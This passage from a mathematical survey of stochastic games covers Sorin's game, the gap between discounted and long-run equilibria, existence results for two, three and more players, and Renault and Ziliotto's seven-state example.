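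This matters when the only reason δ is close to one is that the stages are short. If the partners watch a continuously changing output with constant random noise, a stage half as long gives them about half as much information about effort. Detectability and 1 − δ then fall together, so acting more often does not make cooperation easier. Larger groups face a similar limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated games with many players* shows that when each player's action is subject to independent noise, cooperation is impossible if the signals can carry too little information per player compared with the discount rate.

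## Sorin's game: discounted equilibria that stay away from the long-run ones

In the noisy partnership, discounting lowers the partners' payoffs because they cannot see each other's effort. Patient players can also get lower payoffs in a game where they see everything. *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game* (Sorin, 1986) gives an example with one non-absorbing state and two actions for each player. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

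| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | (1, 0)∗ | (0, 2)∗ |
| **B** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

In Sorin's game, player 1 has the same payoffs as in the Big Match, but player 2 has separate interests. Game theorists also call this game the Paris Match, and *The big match and the Paris match* discusses it as an extension of the Big Match. Player 1 decides when the game ends, and player 2's choice at that stage decides how. While the game is open, the two payoffs add up to 1. After T they add up to 1 or 2 forever, so the players have a joint interest in ending the game, provided they can agree on how.

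Sorin's game shows that a limit point of discounted equilibrium payoffs, as λ tends to 0, need not be an equilibrium payoff for players who care only about the long run. Its only discounted equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 2/3), for every δ, and this is not a uniform equilibrium payoff. The opposite conjecture was natural and, if true, would have proved that long-run equilibria exist, because Mertens had shown that discounted games always have such a limit point. Sorin's game has no equilibrium payoff common to both valuations, unlike the partnership, where permanent shirking is an equilibrium under each.

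### What each player can secure

Player 1's minmax level is 1/2, as in the Big Match. Player 2 can hold player 1 to it by tossing a fair coin at every stage.

Player 2's minmax level is 2/3. Player 2 can secure it by choosing L with probability 2/3 at every stage. Player 2's expected payoff is then 2/3 · 1 = 2/3 at a stage where player 1 plays B, and 1/3 · 2 = 2/3 at every stage from the first time player 1 plays T. In the long run, player 1 can hold player 2 to this level only by reacting to player 2's past choices. If player 1 chose T with a fixed positive probability, player 2 would choose R and eventually receive 2 at every stage. If player 1 never chose T, player 2 would choose L and receive 1. A counter like the one in the Big Match works because it makes T more likely when player 2 has chosen L in more than two thirds of the stages.

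The feasible payoffs form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). Its upper edge consists of the points (a, 2(1 − a)), and those with a between 1/2 and 2/3 give both players at least their minmax levels.

### One equilibrium payoff for every discount factor

Fix λ and let w be the highest payoff that player 2 receives in any equilibrium of the discounted game. In an equilibrium that pays w, let s be the probability of T at the first stage and t the probability of L. Both players must randomise, because each pure choice leads to a contradiction:

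- If s = 1, player 2 chooses R, and player 1 gets 0 instead of the 1/2 that player 1 could secure.
- If t = 1, player 1 chooses T to get 1 for ever, so s = 1.
- If s = 0, player 2 still chooses R with positive probability, since t < 1. But R then pays 0 now and at most w from the next stage on, so w ≤ (1 − λ)w, which is impossible for a positive w.
- If t = 0, player 1 gets 0 from T and more from B, so s = 0.

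Player 2 is therefore indifferent between L and R at the first stage, and would also get w by choosing L there with probability 2/3. This mixture gives player 2 an expected payoff of 2/3 at the first stage whatever player 1 does, and at every later stage if player 1 chooses T. After B, the players continue with some equilibrium, which gives player 2 at most w. So w is a weighted average of 2/3 and an amount no larger than w, with positive weight on 2/3, and is therefore at most 2/3. No equilibrium gives player 2 less than the minmax level of 2/3, so every equilibrium gives exactly 2/3.

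Now let u be player 1's highest equilibrium payoff, and take an equilibrium that pays it. The same argument shows that both players randomise at the first stage. Choosing T gives player 1 a payoff of t, so u = t. Choosing B gives 1 − t at the first stage and at most u afterwards, so

u ≤ λ(1 − u) + (1 − λ)u,

which gives u ≤ 1/2. Every equilibrium therefore pays (1/2, 2/3), and since every discounted game has an equilibrium, this payoff does occur.

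The strategies follow from the same conditions. Since u = t, player 2 chooses L with probability 1/2. For player 2 to be indifferent, L must pay 2/3:

(1 − s)(λ + (1 − λ) · 2/3) = 2/3, or s = λ/(λ + 2).

Player 1 thus chooses T with probability 1/201 at δ = 0.99 and 1/2,001 at δ = 0.999. The players face the same problem at every stage while the game is open, so this stationary profile is the only equilibrium. Each player uses the strategy that holds the other to the minmax level.

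### Finite horizons do not help

With n stages, the equilibrium payoff is again (1/2, 2/3) for every n. In the one-stage game, player 1 chooses T with probability 1/3 and player 2 tosses a fair coin. Suppose the result holds for n − 1 stages. The total payoffs from the two actions of each player at the first of n stages are then:

| | Expected total over n stages |
|---|---|
| Player 2 chooses L | (1 − s)(1 + (n − 1) · 2/3) |
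| Player 2 chooses R | 2sn + (1 − s)(n − 1) · 2/3 |
| Player 1 chooses T | nt |
| Player 1 chooses B | (1 − t) + (n − 1)/2 |

Both players must again randomise. Player 2 is indifferent when 1 − s = 2sn, so s = 1/(2n + 1), and player 1 is indifferent when t = 1/2. Dividing the totals by n gives average payoffs of (1/2, 2/3).

Sorin points out that the players cannot just repeat the one-stage equilibrium. If player 1 chose T with probability 1/3 at every stage, player 2 could always choose R and get about 1.96 at δ = 0.99.

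### Long-run equilibria have to end the game

Consider a uniform equilibrium payoff and a profile that satisfies its definition for some small ε. Let p be the probability that the game stays open forever under this profile.

If stage N is late enough, a game still open at N will almost certainly stay open, and the players' expected averages from then on will add up to little more than 1. But each player could instead plan to switch at N to a strategy that secures their minmax level. The two levels, 1/2 and 2/3, add up to 7/6, so at least one player gets nearly 1/12 less from stage N on than they could secure. Even after allowing for small errors, that player gains at least p/13 in every long enough game by planning the switch. No player can gain more than ε by deviating from an ε-equilibrium, so Sorin concludes that p must be less than about 14ε.

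This condition requires the probability measure over plays to give probability at least 1 − 14ε to the plays that reach (1, 0)∗ or (0, 2)∗, which is 98.6% at ε = 0.001. Payoffs are constant after absorption, so the average payoffs converge on all these plays. The averages may oscillate on plays that are never absorbed, but those plays have total probability at most 14ε, so they change expected payoffs by at most a constant times ε.

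The payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 2) both lie on the line of points (a, 2(1 − a)). A uniform equilibrium payoff is therefore within a constant times ε of this line for every ε, so it lies on the line. It also gives each player at least their minmax level, which leaves only the points with 1/2 ≤ a ≤ 2/3. The discounted payoff (1/2, 2/3) is about 0.15 away from the nearest of these points, which is roughly (0.63, 0.73).

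### How the players can sustain these payoffs

To show that every remaining point is a uniform equilibrium payoff, write b = 1 − a, so that the target is (a, 2b). Player 2 chooses L with probability a at every stage. Player 1 keeps a counter k, which starts at a large number K, rises by a after each R and falls by b after each L. While k is above b, player 1 chooses T with probability

ab / (k(k + a − b)),

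and once k is at or below b, player 1 chooses T with certainty. Sorin uses a probability of about 1/k², but the formula here makes the calculation exact. With a = 1/2, it is the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy with a counter that moves in half-steps. For the target (2/3, 2/3), one can multiply the counter by 3 to get whole numbers. The new counter j rises by 2 after R and falls by 1 after L, and T has probability 2/(j(j + 1)).

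If both players follow the plan, the counter has no tendency to rise or fall. A random walk of this kind almost surely drops to b or below at some stage, unless player 1 chooses T earlier, so the game almost surely ends. Player 2 chooses L with probability a at that stage, whatever happened before, so the expected long-run payoffs are a and 2b. For any fixed K, there is a stage by which the game has ended with probability close to 1, so the average payoffs in all much longer games are close to the target.

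Player 1 cannot gain by deviating. Against player 2's strategy, T gives player 1 an expected payoff of a for ever, and B gives b at each stage. Since a is at least 1/2, b is no larger than a.

**Player 2 can gain very little.** As in the Big Match, it is enough to check every fixed sequence of L and R. Give (1, 0)∗ the score b, (0, 2)∗ the score −a and the open game the score −ab/k. For k above b, the expected score after one more stage is

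- if player 2 chooses R: −a · ab/(k(k + a − b)) + (1 − ab/(k(k + a − b))) · (−ab/(k + a)) = −ab/k
- if player 2 chooses L: b · ab/(k(k + a − b)) + (1 − ab/(k(k + a − b))) · (−ab/(k − b)) = −ab/k.

At or below b the score cannot fall, because player 1 chooses T and the new score is at least −a. So the expected score never drops below its starting value of −ab/K. Let Q be the probability that the game has ended by a given stage. Since an open game has a negative score, it follows that

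P(the game has ended in (0, 2)∗) ≤ bQ + ab/K.

The expected payoff from absorption is thus at most 2bQ + 2ab/K. While the game is open, the counter stays above 0, so player 2 has chosen L fewer than an + K times in n stages. The average on open stages is therefore at most a + K/n, and a is no larger than 2b because a ≤ 2/3. Adding the two parts over n stages limits player 2's expected average to

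2b + 2ab/K + K/n.

Choosing K large, and then n much larger than K, makes the possible gain as small as desired. The uniform equilibrium payoffs are therefore exactly the points (a, 2(1 − a)) with a between 1/2 and 2/3.

These strategies must depend on past play. Thuijsman explains in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games* why no stationary profile is a long-run ε-equilibrium for small ε. Against any stationary strategy of player 1, player 2 has a reply that gives player 2 at least 1 and player 1 only 0, although player 1 could secure nearly 1/2 by reacting to past play.

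### The same profile under two valuations

The discounted equilibrium also ends the game almost surely, so it meets the absorption condition and the realised average converges on almost every play. The limit is (1, 0) or (0, 2), with probability 1/2 each. The expected long-run average is therefore (1/2, 1), which is also a uniform equilibrium payoff, but the discounted payoff is (1/2, 2/3) for every λ.

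The difference comes from the time before absorption. The game is still open after stage t with probability (2/(2 + λ))^t, so the expected discounted weight on open stages is

Σ₍t≥1₎ λ(1 − λ)^(t−1) (2/(2 + λ))^t = 2/3.

| | Share of the discounted weight | Player 1's expected stage payoff | Player 2's expected stage payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game open | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Game over | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
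| Discounted payoff | | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The expected wait for T is 1 + 2/λ stages, or 201 stages at δ = 0.99 and 2,001 at δ = 0.999. As in the Big Match, the wait grows in proportion to the players' horizon. In a uniform ε-equilibrium, by contrast, the same strategy profile must work for all small λ. The time by which the game has almost certainly ended therefore does not depend on λ, and the stages before it carry a share of the discounted weight that tends to zero as λ does.

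The discounted profile has an expected long-run average of (1/2, 1), but it is not a long-run equilibrium because player 2 can gain by choosing R at every stage. Player 2 then almost surely ends up receiving 2 for ever, while player 1 receives 0. In the discounted game, this deviation gains nothing because player 2 receives 0 until then, and those stages carry two thirds of the discounted weight.

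The balance holds only at the right discount rate. Suppose player 1 uses the probability λ/(λ + 2), but player 2's true discount rate is μ. Always choosing R pays player 2

2λ/(λ + 2μ),

always choosing L pays 2μ/(λ + 2μ), and tossing the coin pays the average of the two. The better deviation therefore gains |λ − μ|/(λ + 2μ). If player 1 prepares for δ = 0.99 and player 2's discount factor is 0.999, player 2 gets about 0.92 by tossing the coin and 1.67 by always choosing R.

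### Building long-run equilibria from discounted ones

As λ tends to 0, the discounted strategies approach a profile in which player 1 always chooses B and player 2 tosses a fair coin. This limiting profile gives the payoff (1/2, 1/2), which is neither the limit of the discounted payoffs nor a long-run equilibrium payoff. Discounted equilibria can still help in finding long-run ones. Vrieze and Thuijsman (1989), in *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States*, used them to construct long-run ε-equilibria in every finite two-player game with a single non-absorbing state.

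They take a sequence of stationary discounted equilibria that converges as λ tends to 0, and compare the limiting profile's long-run average payoffs with the limit of the discounted payoffs.

- If the limiting profile ends the game almost surely, the two agree. The players follow the profile for a long time and switch to punishment if the game is still open.
- If the limiting profile never ends the game but pays each player at least the limit of the discounted payoffs, the players follow it and check how often the opponent chooses each action. They punish a player whose frequencies stray too far.
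- If the limiting profile never ends the game and pays someone less, absorption must have made up the difference in the discounted equilibria. One player's strategy then splits into a part that keeps the game open and a rare part that ends it.

In Sorin's game, player 2 gets only 1/2 from the limiting profile, although the discounted payoff is always 2/3. Player 1's strategy splits into B, which keeps the game open, and T, which ends it. Against a fair coin, T pays (1/2, 1). Player 2's discounted payoff combines the two parts:

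2/3 = (2/3) · 1/2 + (1/3) · 1.

The part that ends the game must give player 2 more than 2/3, since the other part gives less. The construction keeps player 2's coin toss and has player 1 use a counter of the Big Match type to decide when to play T, with threats to deter other deviations. This gives the long-run equilibrium payoff (1/2, 1). Only player 1's timing differs from the discounted equilibrium. Thuijsman reports that studying this example led to the general method, and Vieille later proved that every finite two-player stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff.

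### What the gap means

For a fixed λ, a small change in the probability of T changes the discounted payoffs only slightly. In *Classification and Basic Tools*, Sorin calls discounted and finite games the "compact case" because, under natural assumptions, the sets of mixed strategies are compact and payoffs vary continuously with strategies. The long-run average payoff is not continuous in this way. Against a fair coin, any fixed positive probability of T gives player 2 an expected long-run average of 1, while a probability of zero gives 1/2. As λ goes to zero, the equilibrium probability λ/(λ + 2) also goes to zero, where the long-run payoff jumps.

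Sorin concludes that the equilibria of the discounted game and the finitely repeated game are not good approximations of those of the infinite game. A stricter equilibrium concept would not remove the difference, because (1/2, 2/3) is already the only discounted equilibrium payoff. Sorin also notes that the long-run equilibria are the good outcomes. Each gives both players at least as much as the discounted equilibrium, and a long-run equilibrium payoff such as (0.6, 0.8) gives both more. By contrast, Renault and Ziliotto recall in *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games* that in repeated games with one state and visible actions, the discounted Nash equilibrium payoffs converge to the full set of uniform equilibrium payoffs.

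The discounted equilibrium is also odd because player 2's strategy does not guarantee player 2's equilibrium payoff, a feature Sorin traces to earlier work by Aumann and Maschler. Player 2 gets 2/3 by tossing a fair coin, but this guarantees only 1/2, because player 1 might never choose T. Choosing L with probability 2/3 would guarantee 2/3. If player 2 did this, player 1's best reply would be to choose T at once, and both would get 2/3. But this is not an equilibrium, since player 2 would want to switch to R when expecting T.

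One can reply that real players discount. On this view, the long-run average is only a mathematical idealisation, and if its result differs from the result at every discount factor below one, the idealisation is wrong. Renault and Ziliotto study extremely patient players who still discount. In their own examples, they regard the limits of stationary discounted equilibria as the natural outcomes. The same approach would select (1/2, 2/3) in Sorin's game.

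This reply is convincing if the players know the discount factor and act on every gain, however small. Sorin's theorem then rules out any other equilibrium, even at δ = 0.999999. But the long-run equilibria also describe players who discount, because a uniform ε-equilibrium is by definition an ε-equilibrium of every discounted game with small enough λ. The only difference from an exact equilibrium is that the players leave some small gains unused.

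The target (1/2, 1) provides an example of such a gain. Suppose player 1 uses the original Blackwell–Ferguson counter, which moves in whole steps and starts at K. When it reaches 1, player 1 is certain to choose T, so player 2 could choose R and get 2 instead of tossing the coin for an expected payoff of 1. If player 2 tosses the coin until then, the probability that the counter reaches 1 while the game is still open is exactly 1/K. With K = 100, waiting for this opportunity raises player 2's expected long-run average by 0.01. Players who ignore gains of that size can get close to (1/2, 1) once they are patient enough, without knowing how patient they are. To play the exact discounted equilibrium, however, player 1 has to match the probability of T to player 2's discount rate.

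## Three or more players: does a long-run equilibrium always exist?

Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has an equilibrium in stationary strategies for every discount factor below one. The usual proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which requires payoffs to vary continuously with the strategies. Long-run average payoffs can change discontinuously, as in Sorin's game, and Solan (2000), in *Stochastic Games with 2 Non-Absorbing States*, calls this the basic difficulty of games without discounting. Sorin's game also shows that taking limits of discounted equilibria does not avoid this difficulty. Every finite two-player game nevertheless has a uniform equilibrium payoff, but whether this is true for three or more players is an open question.

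### How Vieille solved the two-player case

Vrieze and Thuijsman's construction covers only two-player games with one non-absorbing state. Vieille proved the general two-player theorem in two papers in 2000. The first, *Two-Player Stochastic Games I*, reduces the problem to recursive games, which pay 0 until they reach an absorbing state. The second solves the recursive games that the reduction produces.

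Adding a constant to a player's payoffs does not change that player's incentives, so Vieille can assume that player 1's payoffs are all negative and player 2's are all positive. For the reduction, Vieille starts with the zero-sum games in which one player tries only to lower the other's payoff, and takes limits of optimal discounted strategies in these games as δ approaches one. Vieille then looks for sets of states in which small changes to these limiting strategies let the players move from any state to any other without leaving the set.

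- In some of these sets, the players can share their time among the states so that each gets at least as much as from deviating and being punished. Threats make this an equilibrium, so Vieille turns the set into absorbing states with those payoffs.
- From other sets, the players can leave by an agreed exit that gives both of them good enough prospects. One player may be able to leave alone, or both may have to choose unusual actions at the same stage. Vieille replaces play inside the set by the agreed exit.

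Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*, explain the central step. It concerns a set of states where each player's minmax level is constant and which neither player can leave alone without lowering their own prospects. Either the game has an ε-equilibrium from every state in the set, or the players can leave together on terms that suit both. If the remaining stage payoffs are set to 0, every equilibrium payoff of the new game is also an equilibrium payoff of the original.

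In the new game, player 2 receives a positive payoff only if the game ends, and can make it end whatever player 1 does. The game must therefore end with high probability under any ε-equilibrium. Vieille's second paper uses stationary strategies of player 2 that give every action a positive probability. The game almost surely ends against these strategies, so long-run payoffs become continuous and a fixed-point theorem applies. Vieille then lets the smallest probabilities tend to zero and uses the behavior of the fixed points in this limit to construct ε-equilibria.

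### A game in which the players have to take turns

With three players, even a game with one non-absorbing state can require a new kind of equilibrium. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze gave an example in *Cyclic Markov equilibria in stochastic games* (1997). At each stage, every player continues or quits. If everyone continues, all receive 0 and play again. If anyone quits, the game ends and the players receive the following payoffs for ever.

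| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 only | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 only | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 only | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who quits alone gets 1, the next player in the circle gets 3, and the remaining player gets 0. Each player therefore wants the previous player in the circle to quit, but would rather quit than let the next player do so.

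**Stationary strategies fail.** Suppose the players quit with fixed probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at every stage. If all three are zero, any player can gain by quitting. If only player 1 quits, player 3 gets 0 but could get 1 by quitting. The same problem arises if only player 2 or only player 3 quits. So in a stationary equilibrium, at least two players must quit with positive probability.

For player 1, quitting now pays 1 − p₃, while never quitting pays

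p₃(3 − 2p₂)/(p₂ + p₃ − p₂p₃).

Comparing the two shows that player 1 is willing to quit only if p₂ ≥ 2p₃. By symmetry, player 2 is willing only if p₃ ≥ 2p₁, and player 3 only if p₁ ≥ 2p₂. If all three quit with positive probability, then p₁ ≥ 2p₂ ≥ 4p₃ ≥ 8p₁, which is impossible. If only players 1 and 2 quit with positive probability, then p₃ is zero and player 2's condition fails. The other pairs fail in the same way. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze also rule out stationary ε-equilibria for small ε.

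With discounting, there is a symmetric stationary equilibrium in which each player quits with a probability p close to λ. At δ = 0.99, p is about 0.0096 and each player's payoff is 1 − p, or about 0.990. As δ approaches one, the payoffs tend to (1, 1, 1), and about a quarter of the discounted weight falls on stages before anyone quits. Those stages do not affect the long-run average, so under that criterion the same strategies give each player about 4/3. But a player who deviates by never quitting gets about 3/2, so the strategies are not a long-run equilibrium.

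**Taking turns works.** Let player 1 quit with probability 1/2 at the first stage while the others continue. If the game is still open, player 2 does the same at the second stage and player 3 at the third, and then the cycle starts again. With g for the expected payoffs at the start of a cycle,

g = ½(1, 3, 0) + ¼(0, 1, 3) + ⅛(3, 0, 1) + ⅛g,

which gives g = (1, 2, 1).

| Player who may quit | Payoffs after quitting | Payoffs if the game continues | Expected payoffs at this stage |
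|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Player 2 | (0, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Player 3 | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |

At the first stage, player 1 gets 1 from either quitting or continuing, so is willing to toss the coin. Player 3 gets 1 from quitting, whatever player 1 does. If player 3 continues, player 3 gets 0 if player 1 quits and 2 if player 1 continues. These outcomes are equally likely, so player 3 expects 1 from continuing and gains nothing by quitting. Player 2 expects 2 from continuing and only 1/2 from quitting.

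The same calculation holds at every stage, with the roles rotated. Longer deviations do not help either, because the other two players almost surely end the game. For example, if player 1 never quits, player 2 ends the game with probability 2/3 and player 3 with probability 1/3, so player 1's expected payoff is still 1.

On average, one stage passes before the stage at which someone quits, so expected payoffs are within 3/n of (1, 2, 1) in the n-stage game and within 3λ of it in the discounted game. Payoffs are 0 until someone quits, so a player who deviates cannot get more over a finite horizon than in the long run. Hence (1, 2, 1) is a uniform equilibrium payoff. The average payoff converges almost surely to (1, 3, 0), (0, 1, 3) or (3, 0, 1), with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

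Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium* explains the cycle geometrically. While it is player 1's turn to risk quitting, player 1's payoff must stay at 1, so the payoffs move along the line from (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 2). Player 2's turn takes them to (2, 1, 1), and player 3's turn takes them back to (1, 2, 1). The equilibrium payoffs are exactly the points on the edges of this triangle. The players can also spread a turn over many stages. If player 1 quits with probability 0.01 per stage, a turn takes about 69 stages.

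### Three players solved, four players open

*Three-Player Absorbing Games* (Solan, 1999) proves that every three-player game with one non-absorbing state has a long-run equilibrium payoff. Like Vrieze and Thuijsman's proof for two players, the proof follows stationary discounted equilibria as δ approaches one.

The turn-taking game illustrates the main step. The open stages pay less than the limit (1, 1, 1) of the discounted payoffs, so the payoffs after someone quits must make up the difference, as in Sorin's game. These later payoffs therefore give each player an average of at least 1, which is what that player would get by quitting alone. In a three-player game with this structure, it is enough for constructing a cycle that some mixture of the payoffs from quitting alone gives each player at least what that player would get by quitting alone.

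This argument fails if some players get high payoffs while the game is open. Solan therefore studies a modified game in which a player's payoff at an open stage never exceeds that player's minmax level. This does not change the minmax levels in the limit. When players have more actions, there are more ways to end the game. A combinatorial lemma shows that if no cycle gives a long-run equilibrium, some combination of exits does.

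In a quitting game, each player can only continue or quit. Every three-player quitting game has either a stationary ε-equilibrium or one in which at most one player quits with positive probability at each stage. Solan and Solan (2017), in *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems*, recall a four-player example by Solan and Vieille that has ε-equilibria, but none of either form when ε is small. In the equilibria commonly constructed in earlier existence proofs, players stay close to one stationary profile and add rare exits and threats, but this does not work in the four-player example.

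Solan and Vieille therefore worked backwards in time, looking for a sequence of payoff vectors in which each vector is an equilibrium payoff of a one-stage game where the players receive the next vector if nobody quits. The triangle's corners, repeated forever, form such a sequence. In 2001 they proved that cyclic ε-equilibria exist in quitting games with any number of players if a player gets 1 for quitting alone and at most 1 for quitting together with others. Without such conditions, even four-player quitting games remain unsolved.

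### What a mediator's private signals add

Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has a uniform equilibrium payoff if a mediator can send the players private signals during play. These signals depend only on earlier signals, so the mediator does not have to observe the game.

The mediator does the players' randomising for them. Before each stage, it draws an action for each player and each possible history, and tells each player only their own recommended actions. The players know which history has occurred, so they know which recommendation applies. One stage later, the mediator reveals all the recommendations, so the other players can immediately punish anyone who disobeyed. Players therefore no longer have to be indifferent between the actions the mediator might recommend.

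The signals must be private because a player who knew another's signal might want to act differently. In the turn-taking game, if player 3 knew that player 1 was about to quit, player 3 would quit too and get 1 instead of 0.

For example, a mediator can give each of the three players a payoff of 4/3 in this game. At each stage, with probability 3/10, it picks one player uniformly at random and tells that player to quit. Otherwise, it tells everyone to continue.

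- **Told to quit:** obeying pays 1. After a refusal, the others can hold the player to 1/2. To punish player 1, for instance, player 2 quits for certain and player 3 quits with probability 1/2.
- **Told to continue:** obeying pays 37/27, or about 1.37, while quitting pays 8/9.

Everyone obeys the mediator, and each player is equally likely to end the game. The payoff (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) lies inside the triangle, so the players cannot reach it in equilibrium without the mediator. Here the mediator uses the same probabilities at every stage. Solan and Vieille proved that a mediator can always do this in recursive games with no negative absorbing payoffs.

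Solan and Vohra showed in 2002 that if a game has only one non-absorbing state, private signals sent once before play are enough for a long-run equilibrium to exist. Nobody has extended their result to all finite stochastic games.

Public signals are a weaker aid, because everyone sees the same message. In *Sunspot Equilibrium in General Quitting Games*, Solan and Solan (2018) study quitting games in which players may have several ways to continue and to quit. They prove that these games have ε-equilibria with a public signal at every stage when the payoffs after quitting are positive.

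Players can sometimes produce such signals themselves. If two players each have two actions that keep the game going, each can play either one with probability 1/2, and they can count a match as heads. Neither player can change the odds alone. In *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins*, Solan, Solan and Solan (2018) use lotteries of this kind to replace the public signal when at least two players have more than one way to continue and every player has exactly one way to quit.

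### The 2025 theorem: ending the game together

*Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) proves that a long-run equilibrium exists without a mediator in another class of games with any number of players. These games have one non-absorbing state, where all stage payoffs are 0, and every payoff after absorption is positive.

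The theorem also restricts the transitions. Two action profiles that are certain to keep the game open are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and these links divide all such profiles into connected groups. A group is rectangular if it consists of all combinations of actions from one set per player. The theorem applies when no group is rectangular.

In a quitting game, the only action profile that does not end the game is the one where everyone continues. This profile forms a rectangular group, so the theorem does not apply. A variant gives each player a third action, pressing a button, which ends the game only if at least two players press at the same stage. The game then continues if nobody quits and at most one player presses. These profiles form one group, which is not rectangular because it contains each player pressing alone but not two players pressing together. With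 positive payoffs, the theorem covers this variant for any number of players.

A non-rectangular group always has a joint exit, where several players can end the game together from a situation in which no smaller number of them could. The proof uses joint exits to extend the backward method from quitting games. Suppose the players receive payoffs w if the game is still open after a block of stages. Solan and Vieille construct an approximate equilibrium for the block, under which the game ends with positive probability, and write f(w) for its payoffs.

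- If someone would rather end the game than wait for w, however the players try to keep it open, the block is a single stage. Any equilibrium of that stage has a positive probability of ending the game.
- If the players can keep the game open in such a way that nobody prefers to end it alone and one player is indifferent, that player ends it with a small probability.
- In the remaining case, the players can keep the game open while everyone strictly prefers waiting to ending it alone. They then use a joint exit, with just enough probability to make one of them indifferent. If the joint exit paid everyone well enough, it would already give an equilibrium by itself.

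The proof needs the restriction on transitions in the third case. A joint exit also makes cheating easier to detect. Suppose two players each choose their part of the exit with probability 0.01 per stage. Both do so in the same stage with probability 0.0001, so the total exit probability reaches 1/2 after about 6,900 stages. Each player should choose the exit action about 69 times in that period, which the others can check.

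The last step links the blocks. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Solan and Vieille start from the vector (1, …, 1) after the final block and apply f repeatedly to find the payoffs before each earlier block. The probabilities of the game ending in each block could shrink so fast that their sum stays small. The construction therefore allows small jumps between blocks, totalling at most δ′, and makes these probabilities add up to at least 1/δ′. The probability that the game continues past every block is then at most e^(−1/δ′), which is 0.7% for δ′ = 0.2. The players almost never reach the end, so it hardly matters that they could not obtain the final payoffs.

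The resulting equilibrium payoffs are also uniform. Since the payoff is 0 in the open state and positive after absorption, the expected average payoff can only rise as the horizon grows, and it converges to the long-run payoff.

Solan and Vieille do not know how to combine this method with the lotteries used for some rectangular groups. The proof also relies on positive payoffs, because a player who can end the game alone must get at least the minmax level by doing so. They report a companion result for positive recursive games with any number of states, but it requires public signals.

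### The general question in 2026

Simon (2023) announced a negative answer in *A Stochastic Game without Approximate Equilibria*. The proposed example, the Mousetrap, has four players: a mouse, a cat and two dogs. The mouse announces how it will probably move, the cat can gain if the announcement is misleading, and either dog can end the game. Simon argues that the mouse can secure a payoff of 1/1,000 but would get at most 10^(−13) in any sufficiently accurate approximate equilibrium, so no such equilibrium can exist.

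Some payoffs in the Mousetrap are sums over stages, but Simon notes that adding finitely many states can turn them into long-run averages, so a correct proof would have settled the question. Researchers have not accepted the Mousetrap as a counterexample, and Solan and Vieille still described the problem as open in December 2025.

In July 2026, Neyman called the question of whether a long-run equilibrium always exists "a foundational open problem in game theory". According to Neyman, the solved cases include all finite two-player games, three-player games with one non-absorbing state, and games with perfect information, in which only one player acts at a time.

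## Renault and Ziliotto's game: equilibria that exist only at certain discount factors

Vieille proved that every finite two-player game has a uniform equilibrium payoff, but the set of discounted equilibrium payoffs may not converge as δ approaches one. In Sorin's game, this set is the same at every δ. Renault and Ziliotto constructed the first finite two-player games in which the set has no limit. They wanted to study actions with irreversible effects, such as investing or extracting an exhaustible resource. Most folk theorems for stochastic games exclude such actions by assuming that the starting state does not matter in the long run.

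### Seven states

The game starts in state k₁. Player 1 alone decides what happens there, and player 2 alone decides in k₂.

| State | Choices | Payoffs at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ | Player 1: T leads to (1/2, 0)∗, B leads to k₂ | (1/2, 0) after T, (1/2, 1/2) after B |
| k₂ | Player 2: L leads to (0, 1/2)∗, R leads to k₃ | (1/2, 1/2) |

In k₃ both players choose:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
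| **T** | (1, 0) | (−1, −1)∗ |
| **B** | (−1, −1)∗ | (0, 1)∗ |

The four starred payoffs are absorbing states, which makes seven states in all. As long as the players choose T and L in k₃, player 1 receives everything and the state does not change. If they choose B and R, player 2 receives everything from then on. If only one of them switches, both receive −1 forever.

In one equilibrium, which exists at every δ, player 1 chooses T at the first stage. Player 2 would choose L in k₂, and in k₃ player 1 would play T and player 2 would play L forever. The payoff is (1/2, 0). Player 2 can get more only if player 1 chooses B.

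### Why δ^N has to equal 1/2

Suppose that an equilibrium reaches k₃ with positive probability, and let (x, y) be the players' discounted payoffs from there on.

- Player 1 could have had 1/2 for ever by choosing T in k₁. Choosing B pays 1/2 at the first two stages, and player 1 then gets 0 if player 2 chooses L. So x must be at least 1/2.
- Player 2 could have had 1/2 for ever by choosing L in k₂, so y must also be at least 1/2.
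- The two payoffs never add up to more than 1 at any stage, so x = y = 1/2.

This leaves no room for a mismatch, which would bring the sum below 1. Neither player can therefore randomise in k₃, since the other could not be sure of matching the result. They must play T and L for a fixed number N of stages and then switch together. The first N stages carry a share 1 − δ^N of the discounted weight, so the payoffs are

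(1 − δ^N, δ^N),

and both equal 1/2 only if δ^N = 1/2.

If δ is an N-th root of 1/2 for some positive integer N, the plan is an equilibrium. Neither player gains by deviating in k₃, because switching alone or failing to switch leads to a payoff of −1 forever. Player 1 gets 1/2 from either action in k₁, so can mix between them. If player 1 chooses B with probability p, player 2's expected payoff is p/2. The equilibrium payoffs are therefore all the points (1/2, x) with x between 0 and 1/2.

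At any other δ, no equilibrium reaches k₃. Player 2 would then choose L in k₂, which makes B worse than T for player 1, so (1/2, 0) is the only equilibrium payoff. Both results also hold for subgame-perfect equilibria.

At δ = 0.95, for example, no N works:

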